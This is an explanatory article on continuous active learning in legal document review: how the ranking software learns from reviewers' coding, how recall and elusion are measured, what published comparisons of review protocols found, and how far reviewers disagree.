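# Human oversight of continuous active learning in legal document review

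## Document discovery and why lawyers use ranking software

Discovery, called disclosure in England, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over documents that the other side has requested. In a dispute between companies, the files are mostly emails, text messages, spreadsheets and scanned paper, and there can be millions of them, far more than a team of lawyers could read in the time available. Many lawyers therefore use software that ranks the documents by likely relevance, so that people read the most promising ones first. One widely used kind, continuous active learning, keeps revising its ranking based on how people judged the documents they have already read. Documents that stay at the bottom usually go unread. Human oversight means that lawyers can steer the ranking, decide when to stop reading, and find out what the search missed.

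### What the producing party must do

*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the duty to produce documents in United States federal courts. The party seeking documents (the requesting party) serves a request for production, which must describe each item or category "with reasonable particularity". The party holding them (the producing party) normally has 30 days to respond in writing, but the documents may follow later. The duty covers anything in that party's possession, custody or control that is relevant to a claim or defence, is not privileged, and is proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality takes into account the amount of money in dispute, the parties' resources, and whether the burden of a search outweighs its likely benefit, so a party does not have to find every relevant document regardless of expense.

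Lawyers first identify the people whose files matter, copy their mailboxes and shared folders, and load the contents into a review platform. Someone must then decide whether each document is responsive, meaning that it falls within a request. Lawyers often call these documents "relevant", although an email can bear on the dispute and still fall outside every request. The lawyers withhold any responsive documents that are privileged, chiefly confidential communications between lawyer and client, and hand over the rest. Rule 26 lets a party demand the return of a privileged document that it produced by accident, but the opponent may already have read it.

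The requesting party learns about only some of the documents that the other side does not produce. A party that withholds a document as privileged must say so and describe it well enough for others to assess the claim. Lawyers usually do this in a list called a privilege log, although the rules do not require one (Arnold & Porter, *New Privilege Log Rules Are Here*, 2025). Since December 1, 2025, amendments adopted by the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) have required the parties to discuss the timing and method of privilege claims when they plan discovery. A party that objects to a request must also state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Rules 26 and 34 impose no similar duty for documents that the producing party judged non-responsive or never found, so the opponent receives no list of them.

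Document review is hard to oversee because the party that searches has an interest in the result, and the requesting party cannot see what the search left out. The documents an opponent most wants are often the ones that do the most damage, and every extra week of reading costs money. The requesting party can ask the court to compel a fuller response, and Rule 37 treats an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but it first needs some reason to think that documents are missing. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, lists possible clues in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article for ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists. They include gaps in the dates of someone's email, a report that other documents mention but nobody produced, and a regulatory filing with no counterpart in the production. These clues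 are indirect, and a careless search can look much the same as a dishonest one from outside.

### The people in a review

The case lawyers run the lawsuit and answer the requests, and one of them signs the response. A subject-matter expert is a lawyer who knows the case well and whose coding (the labels a reader gives each document) is often the standard for everyone else's. First-pass reviewers do most of the reading. They are often lawyers on short contracts, and may know little about the dispute beyond their written instructions. A vendor commonly supplies the software and technical staff. Guruli (2026), in *10 Things New Lawyers Should Know About Technology-Assisted Review*, adds workflow managers and data specialists to the team, and advises young lawyers to learn enough about the tool to explain to a judge or an opponent how it ranks documents.

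The opposing party's lawyers may negotiate the search method beforehand and challenge the result afterwards. The judge settles what the two sides cannot agree on, sometimes with the help of a court-appointed special master, and relies heavily on what the parties choose to present. On the producing party's team, the people who read most of the documents are seldom those who know the case best.

### Reading everything, or searching by keyword

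The most direct method is exhaustive manual review, in which a person reads every document and codes it as responsive or not, often adding labels for privilege, confidentiality or particular issues. In *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2018) describe the usual quality control: a more authoritative reviewer rereads a portion of the documents and corrects the coding where necessary. For the vast majority of documents, however, the first reader's decision is the only one. They also note that lawyers seldom review exhaustively except in the smallest matters. The obstacle is expense. Guruli calls document review the most expensive part of discovery, even with software in common use.

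Lawyers have traditionally cut the cost of review by culling the collection. They limit it to certain people and dates, then to documents that contain at least one of a list of search terms. Reviewers read the matches, and the lawyers presume the rest are non-responsive without looking at them. The saving is large, although according to Grossman and Cormack, reviewers may still read ten irrelevant documents for every relevant one.

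Search-term culling and review each miss responsive documents, and the losses compound. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives an example in which the search terms match 70 percent of the responsive documents and the reviewers recognise 70 percent of those, so the whole process finds 49 percent. A lawyer who quotes only the figure for the search terms greatly overstates how much the process found. Teams often test the reviewers' work but not the culled documents, although no later stage can recover what culling removed.

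### Five measures and one small collection

Suppose a collection holds 10,000 documents, none of them privileged, and 100 are actually responsive. A keyword search picks out 1,000 documents. Reviewers read those and code 50 as responsive, wrongly including some documents and wrongly excluding others.

| Group | Documents | Truly responsive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Read and coded responsive | 50 | 40 |
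| Read and coded non-responsive | 950 | 15 |
| Never read | 9,000 | 45 |
| Whole collection | 10,000 | 100 |

Richness is the share of a collection that is responsive, here 100 of 10,000 documents, or 1 percent. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, here 40 of 100, or 40 percent. Precision is the share of the documents identified as responsive that actually are, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The null set is the 9,950 documents excluded from production, whether read or unread, though some writers, including Forrest, use the term only for the unread documents. Elusion is the share of the unread documents that are responsive, here 45 of 9,000, or 0.5 percent.

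A review can have low elusion and still miss most of the responsive documents. Elusion here is 0.5 percent, meaning that one in every 200 unread documents was responsive. Yet the review missed 60 of the 100 responsive documents, 45 because nobody opened them and 15 because a reviewer coded them wrongly. Elusion is low mainly because responsive documents are rare. If all 100 had remained among the 9,000 unread documents, elusion would still have been only 1.1 percent, with a recall of zero.

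A review with excellent recall can have the same elusion, so the number of documents missed means little without the number found. If the collection had held 900 responsive documents, and the reviewers had found 855 and left 45 unread, elusion would again be 0.5 percent but recall would be 95 percent.

These measures apply to any review, including one done entirely by hand. In a real case, no reviewer is infallible, so lawyers must estimate the figures from samples, with a margin of error.

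### The Blair and Maron experiment

The best-known evidence on keyword searching in litigation comes from Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on a database of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that defence lawyers had used in a large corporate lawsuit. According to Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, the City of San Francisco was suing the contractors who built the Bay Area Rapid Transit system over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance, with $237 million at stake. Later accounts sometimes describe the case as one about a train accident, but an accident was only part of it.

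Two defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned the requests into queries and sent the lawyers copies of the documents they found. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met the need, which the test defined as finding more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

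Blair and Maron then looked for what the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the remaining database that seemed likely to contain relevant material and gave them to the same lawyers, who did not know that they were judging samples rather than their own search results. The researchers calculated results for 40 of the 51 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Recall averaged 20 percent, ranging from 2.8 to 78.7 percent, and precision averaged 79 percent. Because the samples covered only the promising parts of the database, the recall figures are upper limits.

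The searches missed documents mainly because people used different words for the same thing. For one request, about an accident, the queries combined the word "accident" with several proper names. People who wrote critically about the event did call it an accident, but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. This is a problem in a lawsuit because a search for the obvious word would miss documents written by the people with the most to hide. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more words and phrases that brought up relevant documents. They spent more than 40 hours tracing a device called "trap correction" through four other names, and stopped because they ran out of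 time.

Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. A single common word could return over 10,000 documents, so the searchers required documents to contain other words as well. A query requiring five words finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of all five and the document contains them all. If each of these ten events independently has a 70 percent chance, the query finds 0.7 to the tenth power, or under 3 percent, of the relevant documents.

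Experienced lawyers did not notice that the searches had missed relevant documents. They saw only what the searches returned, and about four-fifths of that was relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. This is plausible, but Blair and Maron's own check was inconclusive. When the lawyers were satisfied with the first set of results, precision averaged 85.4 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the overall average.

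The 1985 study covered only one database and two lawyers, and it used 1980s software. According to Blair, the information scientist Gerard Salton responded that this level of performance was typical of working systems and even rather good, which defends STAIRS more than it defends keyword searching. Results varied more in later tests at the Text Retrieval Conference, a research programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Grossman and Cormack report average recall for search terms of 57 percent in 2006, 22 percent in 2007 and 24 percent in 2008. Results depend on the topics and the terms, but two of the three years were close to the 1985 figure.

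The searchers in the 1985 study were also looking for documents for their own client's defence, so the low recall was not caused by the conflict of interest that arises when a party searches on behalf of its opponent. Elusion, the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant, would have given little warning of the low recall, because under 2 percent of the database was relevant to most requests. For example, if 800 of 40,000 documents are relevant and a search returns 200, of which 160 are relevant, recall is 20 percent, but only about 1.6 percent of the remaining documents are relevant.

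### Technology-assisted review and continuous active learning

Ranking software removes much of the need to guess search terms in advance. Lawyers judge actual documents, and the software learns which features of the text are associated with responsive ones. An unexpected phrase such as "unfortunate situation" can then count towards a document's score even if nobody thought to search for it. In 2011 Grossman and Cormack published an experiment on two software-assisted methods, one that learned from coded documents in this way and one that applied rules written by experts. Both did at least as well as exhaustive manual review with a small fraction of the effort. Grossman and Cormack developed continuous active learning and hold the trademark on its name, so they have a stake in the findings. But they also report that most of the software-assisted methods in the same research programme gave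 inferior results, so a product's label does not guarantee its quality.

Courts in several countries have approved this kind of software. *Technology-Assisted Review for High Recall Retrieval*, a 2025 tutorial at the AI and law conference ICAIL, describes the software's use in civil discovery and related searches as the largest and best-established application of AI in law. Much of the professional discussion is now about generative AI, though Guruli argues that the older methods still have a role.

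Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which software uses human decisions on some documents to rank or classify the rest. Continuous active learning (CAL) is a form of TAR in which reviewers code the top-ranked documents, the software updates the ranking from their decisions, and the cycle repeats until the review stops.

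## How continuous active learning learns from reviewers' decisions

A CAL review starts with a request for production and something that resembles a responsive document. After that, the software relies almost entirely on the reviewers' coding. It moves a document up the ranking when its text resembles documents they coded responsive, and down when it resembles documents they coded non-responsive.

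### The loop, step by step

Ghelani, Cormack and Smucker (2018), in *Refresh Strategies in Continuous Active Learning*, set out the steps of AutoTAR, a version of CAL with openly published code:

1. The lawyers supply a seed. AutoTAR treats a short description of the topic as if it were a responsive document. A single real one would also do, according to Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, though some seeds work better than others.
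2. The software draws 100 random documents and temporarily labels them non-responsive, because a model needs examples of both kinds. Responsive documents are usually rare, so most of these labels are correct. The software drops the 100 after fitting the model and draws new ones next time, so a wrong guess does not last.
3. It fits a model that separates the responsive examples from the non-responsive ones.
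4. It uses the model to score the unreviewed documents and sorts them from highest to lowest.
5. Reviewers read from the top of the list and code each document as responsive or not.
6. The software adds those documents to its examples and returns to step 2, unless the lawyers decide to stop.

Information scientists call this way of choosing examples relevance feedback.

### From text to a score

The software first turns each document into a list of numbers called features. In AutoTAR, each feature stands for one word. Its value rises with the number of times the word occurs in the document and falls with the number of documents in the collection that contain it, so "turbine" counts for more than "the". Cormack and Grossman (2014), in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, instead used every run of four characters in the first 30,000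 characters of a document, including the names of the sender and recipients, the subject line and the date. Each feature was 1 if the run occurred and 0 if it did not.

The choice of features limits what the model can respond to. In the 2014 set-up, a decisive paragraph on the fortieth page of a report would not have affected the report's score. A photograph with no readable text has almost no features that either version can use to score it.

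Logistic regression, the model in AutoTAR, converts the features into an estimated probability that a reviewer would code the document responsive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature, each w is that feature's weight, and b is a constant. The probability is 0.5 when z is 0, close to 1 when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. Fitting the model means finding weights that give high probabilities to the documents people coded responsive and low ones to the rest.

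The 2014 study used a support vector machine, which treats each document as a point in space. If the only features were the words "turbine" and "crack", each document would be a point on a flat map, with one word setting its horizontal position and the other its vertical position. Responsive documents tend to lie near one another, and the method looks for the straight line that separates them from the others with the widest possible gap. With a million features, the line becomes a flat boundary in a million-dimensional space, but the arithmetic is the same. A document far from the boundary on the responsive side gets a high score, while one close to the boundary could be responsive or not. Grossman and Cormack report that logistic regression performs as well as support vector machines in document review, or better.

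Both methods score a document by a weighted sum of its features, so when those features are whole words, a technician can look up which words raised or lowered the document's score.

### How one coding decision changes the ranking

Suppose the request is for documents about why a turbine failed. The collection holds ten documents, and the model uses three words: "turbine", "crack" and "insurer". Each word's feature is 1 if the document contains the word and 0 otherwise, and b stays at 0.

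To simplify the arithmetic, this example fits the model in a single step, starting with all weights at zero. The model therefore starts by giving every document a probability of 0.5, which is 0.5 too low for each responsive example and 0.5 too high for each non-responsive one. The step adds 0.5 to a word's weight for every responsive example that contains the word and subtracts 0.5 for every non-responsive example that does. Real software repeats such corrections many times in smaller steps.

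Document 1, the seed, contains "turbine" and "crack", so each of those words gets a weight of 0.5 and "insurer" stays at 0. Documents 2 and 3 contain both words and rank highest, with z = 1 and a probability of 0.73. The reviewers read both and code Document 2, an engineer's report on the crack, as responsive. Document 3 is an email asking the insurer whether the policy covers a cracked turbine. One reviewer might code it responsive because it discusses the failure, and another might code it non-responsive because it concerns the insurance claim rather than the cause of the failure.

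| Document | Words it contains | Round 1 | Round 2, if document 3 is coded responsive | Round 2, if document 3 is coded non-responsive |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | turbine, crack | seed | – | – |
| 2 | turbine, crack | **0.73** | – | – |
| 3 | turbine, crack, insurer | **0.73** | – | – |
| 4 | turbine | 0.62 | 0.82 | **0.62** |
| 5 | crack | 0.62 | 0.82 | **0.62** |
| 6 | turbine, insurer | 0.62 | **0.88** | 0.50 |
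| 7 | crack, insurer | 0.62 | **0.88** | 0.50 |
| 8 | insurer | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 9 | insurer | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | none of the three | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Bold figures mark the two documents that reviewers read next. If they code document 3 responsive, the weights become 1.5 for "turbine", 1.5 for "crack" and 0.5 for "insurer", and documents 6 and 7 come next. If they code it non-responsive, the weights become 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, and documents 4 and 5 come next. Documents 8 and 9 then drop below document 10, which contains none of the three words.

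Later decisions can undo much of this. Suppose the reviewers coded document 3 responsive, then read documents 6 and 7, found routine insurance correspondence and coded both non-responsive. The weight of "insurer" falls to −0.5, and documents 4 and 5 come next after all. Now suppose they instead coded document 3 non-responsive and documents 4 and 5 responsive. Documents 6 and 7 still come next, because each shares a word with the responsive examples. But documents 8 and 9 stay at the bottom, and if the review ends before anyone reaches them, nobody finds out whether they were responsive.

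The same thing happens with real email. Grossman and Cormack (2016), in *Continuous Active Learning for TAR*, searched 290,099 messages from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida for anything about Apple Inc. The model first learned from an early batch in which a reviewer coded a message about Apple executives relevant and one from a person called Jo A. Apple not relevant. "TechNet" then gained weight because it appeared in relevant messages, and lost weight when a reviewer rejected a message about state broadband. After 70 relevant and 38 non-relevant documents, the software offered one about technology funding for schools that did not mention Apple. If a reviewer had taken a broad view and coded it relevant, the software would have offered more documents about school technology, whether or not they had anything to do with Apple.

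### How often to refit the model

The software can refit its model after every decision or after each batch of decisions. Ghelani and colleagues compared these options on the same Florida emails. They used ten topics, with an average of 4,398 relevant documents each, and simulated reviewers by looking up existing judgements. They measured recall once the simulated reviewer had read as many documents as there were relevant ones, so a perfect ranking would have scored 100 percent.

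Refitting the model after every decision gave 75 percent recall, compared with 70.4 percent for refitting after every 100 decisions. AutoTAR's usual schedule, which starts with single documents and increases the batch size by about a tenth each time, gave 71.5 percent. On an average topic, refitting after every decision found roughly 150 relevant documents sooner than AutoTAR's usual schedule did.

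Simulating 10,000 decisions took 49 minutes when refitting the model after every decision, and less than one minute when refitting it after growing batches. The slower method took about 0.3 seconds per decision, which is tolerable in a collection of this size, but the time grows with the number of documents to score. Refitting after every decision but rescoring only the 1,000 most promising documents, with a full rescoring every 10 or 100 decisions, cut running time by about a fifth with little or no loss of recall.

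*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes CAL as a process in which reviewers keep reading from the old ranking while the software calculates a new one. Their latest decisions therefore take effect a few documents late. Ghelani and colleagues expected the delay to be tiny for one reviewer but did not measure its effect on recall. A team of fifty would review many more documents in the same time.

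### Simple active learning and simple passive learning

Two methods older than CAL separate training from review. In one, simple active learning (SAL), reviewers code the documents the model is least certain about, which are those with a probability near 0.5 or close to the boundary of a support vector machine. This selection method is called uncertainty sampling. The idea is that coding a borderline document improves the model more than confirming one it already scores at 0.98. In the turbine example, after a reviewer coded document 3 non-responsive, SAL would pick from documents 6, 7 and 10, all at 0.50, while CAL picks 4 and 5. When further examples no longer seem to improve the model, a point vendors call stabilization, the team stops training it. The software then ranks the collection a final time, and reviewers read everything above a cut-off.

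In simple passive learning (SPL), people pick the training documents by hand or by keyword, or the software draws them at random; the model has no part in the choice. The team then checks how well the model performs, often by counting overturns (documents on which a reviewer disagrees with it), and adds examples until the result looks adequate. The final review proceeds as in SAL.

| | CAL | SAL | SPL |
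|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply at the start | One responsive document or a description | A coded seed set and usually a coded random control set | A coded training set, random or hand-picked |
| Documents people code next | Those most likely to be responsive | Those the model is least sure about | More random or hand-picked documents |
| How people decide that training is over | No such decision | By the model's accuracy on the control set | By overturns or similar checks |
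| What people read afterwards | Nothing separate | Documents above a cut-off | Documents above a cut-off |

Building the control set can be a large job. Grossman and Cormack describe teams coding random documents, perhaps 500 at a time, until they have at least 70 relevant ones. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, they have to code about 7,000 documents.

CAL has no separate point at which training ends because each model is used only to choose the next documents for review. Once reviewers have coded those documents, the software replaces the model. The lawyers therefore never have to decide whether a model is good enough to classify the rest of the collection, though they still have to decide when they have read enough. SAL and SPL require both decisions, and a mistake in the first affects everything that follows.

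Because CAL has no separate training phase, every first-pass reviewer helps train the model, and their decisions keep changing the ranking until the review ends. In SAL or SPL, a subject-matter expert can code a few thousand training examples and leave the remaining documents to other reviewers.

### The 2014 comparison

Cormack and Grossman's 2014 study compared all three protocols on eight review tasks. Four came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference and used the same collection of 723,537 documents from Enron, the failed energy company. The other four, which they called A to D, came from three regulators' requests and one subpoena in real legal matters.

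Whenever a protocol in the experiment called for a coding decision, the program looked up how an earlier reviewer had coded the document instead of asking someone to code it. The earlier coding contained mistakes. Measured against a more careful standard, its recall ranged from 84 to 100 percent across the tasks and its precision from 31 to 100 percent. The standard came from the conference's assessors or, in the legal matters, from the documents the party finally produced after a second review and quality checks.

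CAL and SAL began with the same 1,000 documents, drawn from keyword search results, while SPL began with 1,000 random ones. Each protocol then added documents 1,000 at a time. The main measure was the number of documents people would have to read, including the training documents, to reach 75 percent recall. For SAL and SPL, that number depends on when training stops, so the study reported results for three fixed training sizes (2,000, 5,000 and 8,000 documents) and for the best possible size, which a real team could identify only in hindsight.

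| Task | Documents in collection | Responsive documents | CAL | SAL, best size | SAL, fixed sizes | SPL, best size | SPL, fixed sizes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 201 | 723,537 | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 7–237 | 56 | 164–331 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 12–34 | 26 | 26–47 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 7–43 | 99 | 154–521 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 13–55 | 35 | 36–103 |
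| A | 1,118,116 | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 12–210 | 85 | 204–502 |
| B | 409,277 | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 10–119 | 20 | 21–142 |
| C | 293,549 | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 5–10 | 7 | 8–10 |
| D | 405,796 | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 53–60 | 37 | 37–55 |

*The last five columns show thousands of documents read to reach 75 percent recall.*

Across the eight tasks, CAL needed about 75,000 documents in total, SAL 83,000 at its best training sizes, and SPL 365,000 at its best. Choosing SPL's training documents by keyword reduced its total to about 243,000, still more than three times CAL's. In task 201, CAL reached 75 percent recall after people had read less than 1 percent of the collection.

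The gap between CAL and SAL was small when SAL's training stopped at a good time, and in two tasks there was none. Stopping at a bad time made a much larger difference. In task 201, SAL needed 7,000 documents in all when it trained on 5,000, but 237,000 when it trained on 2,000. A team running SAL has to choose when to stop training without knowing those totals. CAL's main advantage over SAL in this study was that it removed this decision, which is easy to get badly wrong.

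The study has several limits. The simulated reviewer always codes a given document the same way, whereas a real reviewer may judge it differently when tired or after reading fifty similar documents. Cormack and Grossman guessed that such effects would favour CAL but did not test this. The main results use one learning algorithm, but repeating most of the experiments with logistic regression gave similar figures. Results with naive Bayes were worse overall, but the protocols ranked in the same order. Between 0.25 and 3.92 percent of each collection was responsive, so the study provides little evidence about collections with a higher proportion of responsive documents.

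The source of the coding matters too. For the four Enron tasks, the simulated reviewer's decisions came from an earlier CAL entry that Cormack and a colleague had submitted to the conference, although the conference's assessors supplied the final measure. In the four legal matters, the simulated reviewer treated any document the original reviewers never saw as non-responsive, so a protocol got no credit for finding something the original search had missed.

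At the 2016 Text Retrieval Conference, an automatic CAL system competed on 34 topics with two human-assisted entries, whose teams could search however they liked. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) reports that once each entry had reported as many documents as there were relevant ones, the automatic system had found 71 percent of the relevant documents and the human-assisted entries 67 and 51 percent. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. One of the human-assisted teams had read documents beforehand without reporting them to the server. When all three entries were allowed the same amount of prior reading, the figures became 79, 67 and 61 percent.

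### Tests by other researchers

Grossman and Cormack hold the CAL trademarks and a patent on a scalable variant of the method, and one or both of them worked on every experiment described so far in this section. They wrote in 2020 that nobody had independently evaluated the commercial products sold as CAL or under similar names.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) tested the protocols separately in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, although Lewis worked for Reveal Data, a review software company. In simulated reviews of news articles and the Florida emails, with a target of 80 percent recall, they compared CAL-style review with uncertainty sampling followed by a separate review phase. When every document cost the same to read, the two-phase method cost between 10 and 21 percent more than CAL, but only the difference on the emails was statistically significant.

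This is because using reviewers' decisions to improve the ranking costs nothing extra if they are going to read the next batch anyway. The argument fails when training documents cost more to read than others. A firm that wants senior lawyers to do the training might pay up to $1,000 an hour for them and $40 for contract reviewers. When training documents cost ten times as much as the rest, the two-phase method was 22 to 40 percent cheaper than CAL. Yang and colleagues therefore called claims that CAL-style review is always superior "simply incorrect". Their figures support CAL when the same reviewers do all the reading at the same rate.

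Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues (2019), who worked for a consulting firm, a law firm and AT&T's legal department, reached a less favourable conclusion about CAL in *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review*, using five real legal matters. They trained logistic regression models, adding 1,000 documents per round that were either the top-ranked, the most uncertain or randomly selected. They then calculated how much of the collection people would have to read if training stopped at the best point.

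| Data set | Richness | Top-ranked, 75% recall | Uncertain, 75% recall | Random, 75% recall | Top-ranked, 90% recall | Uncertain, 90% recall | Random, 90% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 31.4% | 34.1 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 54.2 |
| B | 40.2% | 36.5 | 37.1 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 |
| C | 4.2% | 13.5 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 38.4 |
| D | 13.0% | 14.2 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 26.3 | 23.9 | 28.3 |
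| E | 3.6% | 19.8 | 19.4 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 50.3 |

*Figures are percentages of the collection that people must read. In data sets D and E the aim was to find privileged documents, so richness there means the share that was privileged.*

At 75 percent recall, uncertainty sampling and CAL's method differed by less than one percentage point in every data set. At 90 percent, uncertainty sampling was ahead in four of the five, by up to three points. That saving is real, but to get it a team would have to stop training at a point the researchers identified in hindsight, as in the 2014 study. They also complained that CAL needed far more rounds of modelling, 248 against 63 in data set B. The extra rounds take computing time, but people would have read about half the collection with either method.

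Chhatwal and colleagues recommended starting with random samples where responsive documents are rare, but their figures for total reading do not support this. In data sets C and E, which had the lowest richness, random training required noticeably more reading than either alternative. They based the recommendation on how accurate the models were after the same number of training rounds, not on how much people had to read.

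Together with the 2014 figures, these results suggest that random training usually wastes effort when richness is low, and that CAL and perfectly timed uncertainty sampling require similar amounts of reading. Uncertainty sampling makes less sense when no separate review follows training. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (November 2026), a study of software that orders job applications for an academic hiring committee, found that the software increased the committee's total reading because it led members to read applications they would otherwise have skipped.

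### Neural language models inside the loop

The models in these experiments are simple by current standards, and several researchers have tried replacing them with neural networks already trained on other text. In *Goldilocks*, Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) replaced logistic regression with BERT, a Google language model trained on books and Wikipedia. The main reported saving, 10 to 15 percent on news articles, came from uncertainty sampling. With relevance feedback and equal reading costs, the conditions closest to CAL, BERT required at least 17 percent more reading on the news articles and more than three times as much on the Florida emails, though neither difference was statistically significant. One BERT run took an average of 18 hours on a cluster of graphics processors, while all 178 logistic regression runs together took about an hour on one ordinary processor.

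A neural model's main advantage is that it has information about words that have not yet appeared in any coded document. It may associate "fracture" with "crack" before anyone has coded a document containing "fracture". In CAL this advantage shrinks quickly, because reviewers keep coding documents from the same collection, and those documents add the collection's vocabulary to the training data.

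Neural features helped more when they supplemented ordinary word features. Yang (2024), in *Contextualization with SPLADE for High Recall Retrieval*, used the neural model SPLADE to give each document extra weighted terms suggested by its context. Yang fitted one logistic regression to those terms and another to the documents' actual words, then averaged the two scores. In CAL-style review, this reduced reading by about 10 percent on news articles and 17 percent on the Florida emails, whereas features taken directly from BERT increased reading by 20 and 88 percent. The combined method can still be refitted quickly, as CAL requires, because the neural model processes each document only once, before the review starts.

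Large language models may help most at the beginning of a review. In the hiring study, a large language model ranked applications far better than the researchers' own model when neither had any human labels, but after about two dozen labels there was no detectable difference. Legal reviewers usually make that many decisions in the first hour or so. However, the study covered job applications, and a large lawsuit may involve subtler distinctions.

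The most direct comparison in litigation involves aiR, a generative AI tool that classifies documents from written instructions, made by the review software company Relativity. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR had reached 87.7 percent recall on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, compared with 64.4 percent for Relativity's active-learning product. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, objected that the two figures measured different things. First-pass reviewers had removed documents from the active-learning result but not from aiR's. When the same reviewers made the final decisions for both, recall was 64 percent for active learning and 59.5 percent for aiR. A simulated CAL review that refitted its model after every decision matched the active-learning product's recall with less reading.

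The reanalysis covers one case and one set of instructions for aiR. All the recall figures are based on a sample in which an expert found 73 responsive documents, so the true value for the 64.4 percent recall figure could plausibly be between 52 and 75 percent. The opioid cases also received heavy press coverage, which a language model may have been trained on, and Cormack and Grossman caution that the results may not apply to less publicised disputes.

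## When reviewers disagree or drift

The recall figures in the opioid comparison all depended on one expert's reading of the documents, and the first-pass reviewers often read them differently. A CAL model learns to predict how particular reviewers would code a document, so the quality of its ranking also depends on how well they understand the request. Competent lawyers working from the same request often disagree about which documents it covers.

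### Measuring disagreement

Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers by their overlap, also called the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents that both code responsive, divided by the number that at least one of them codes responsive. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 documents and each codes 10 responsive, with 5 in common. Together they coded 15 documents responsive, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. The first reviewer's recall and precision, measured against the second reviewer's coding, would both be 50 percent.

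The same two reviewers agreed on 90 of the 100 documents, including 85 that both coded non-responsive. When few documents are responsive, two reviewers can agree on almost every document and still hand over very different sets.

Cormack and Grossman collected these published figures in their 2026 paper:

| Who coded the documents | Overlap |
|---|---:|
| Original reviewers and a second team, US merger investigation | 0.163 |
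| Original reviewers and a third team, same investigation | 0.158 |
| Retired intelligence analysts, first pair | 0.295 |
| Retired intelligence analysts, second pair | 0.350 |
| One archivist judging twice, emails under a legal hold | 0.806 |
| Same archivist, public records | 0.602 |
| Same archivist, restricted records | 0.642 |

The merger investigation shows how much the choice of measure matters. The overlap of 0.16 is low, but any two of the three reviews gave the same code to between 70.2 and 75.5 percent of the documents (Grossman and Cormack, 2012, *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*).

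Grossman and Cormack's 2020 guide gives a rule of thumb that when one competent team codes documents responsive, a second will confirm at most about 70 percent of them. If both teams code the same number of documents responsive, their overlap is at most about 0.54. The overlap between the professional reviewers in the table was well below that.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Careless mistakes alone can produce a low overlap between two reviewers who understand the request in the same way. In a collection of 10,000 documents, 100 of them responsive, each reviewer might recognise 80 percent of the responsive documents and wrongly code 0.5 percent of the others, about 50 documents, as responsive. If their mistakes are independent, about 64 documents will be coded responsive by both reviewers and about 195 by at least one. Their overlap is then 64/195, or 0.33, about the same as the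 retired analysts' overlap.

In a 2012 article, Grossman and Cormack argued that most disagreement between reviewers comes from human error. Their data came from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference, where first-pass reviewers coded samples of documents as responsive or non-responsive to seven mock requests. Competing teams could appeal any code, and a senior lawyer familiar with the subject decided the appeals. These decisions overturned 28.8 percent of the "responsive" codes and 2.6 percent of the "non-responsive" ones. More than half of the "responsive" codes were wrong by this standard for three of the requests, but only 2.5 percent were wrong for a request about football. Grossman and Cormack reread a random sample of the overturned codes and found a clear right answer in more than 90 percent of them.

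They also invented a game to show that people can disagree widely about a plain fact. Eleven volunteers, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, were asked to pick out which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide. Measuring the Ts would have settled every case, since height and width always differed by more than 5 percent. The volunteers gave nine different answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48 to 96 percent.

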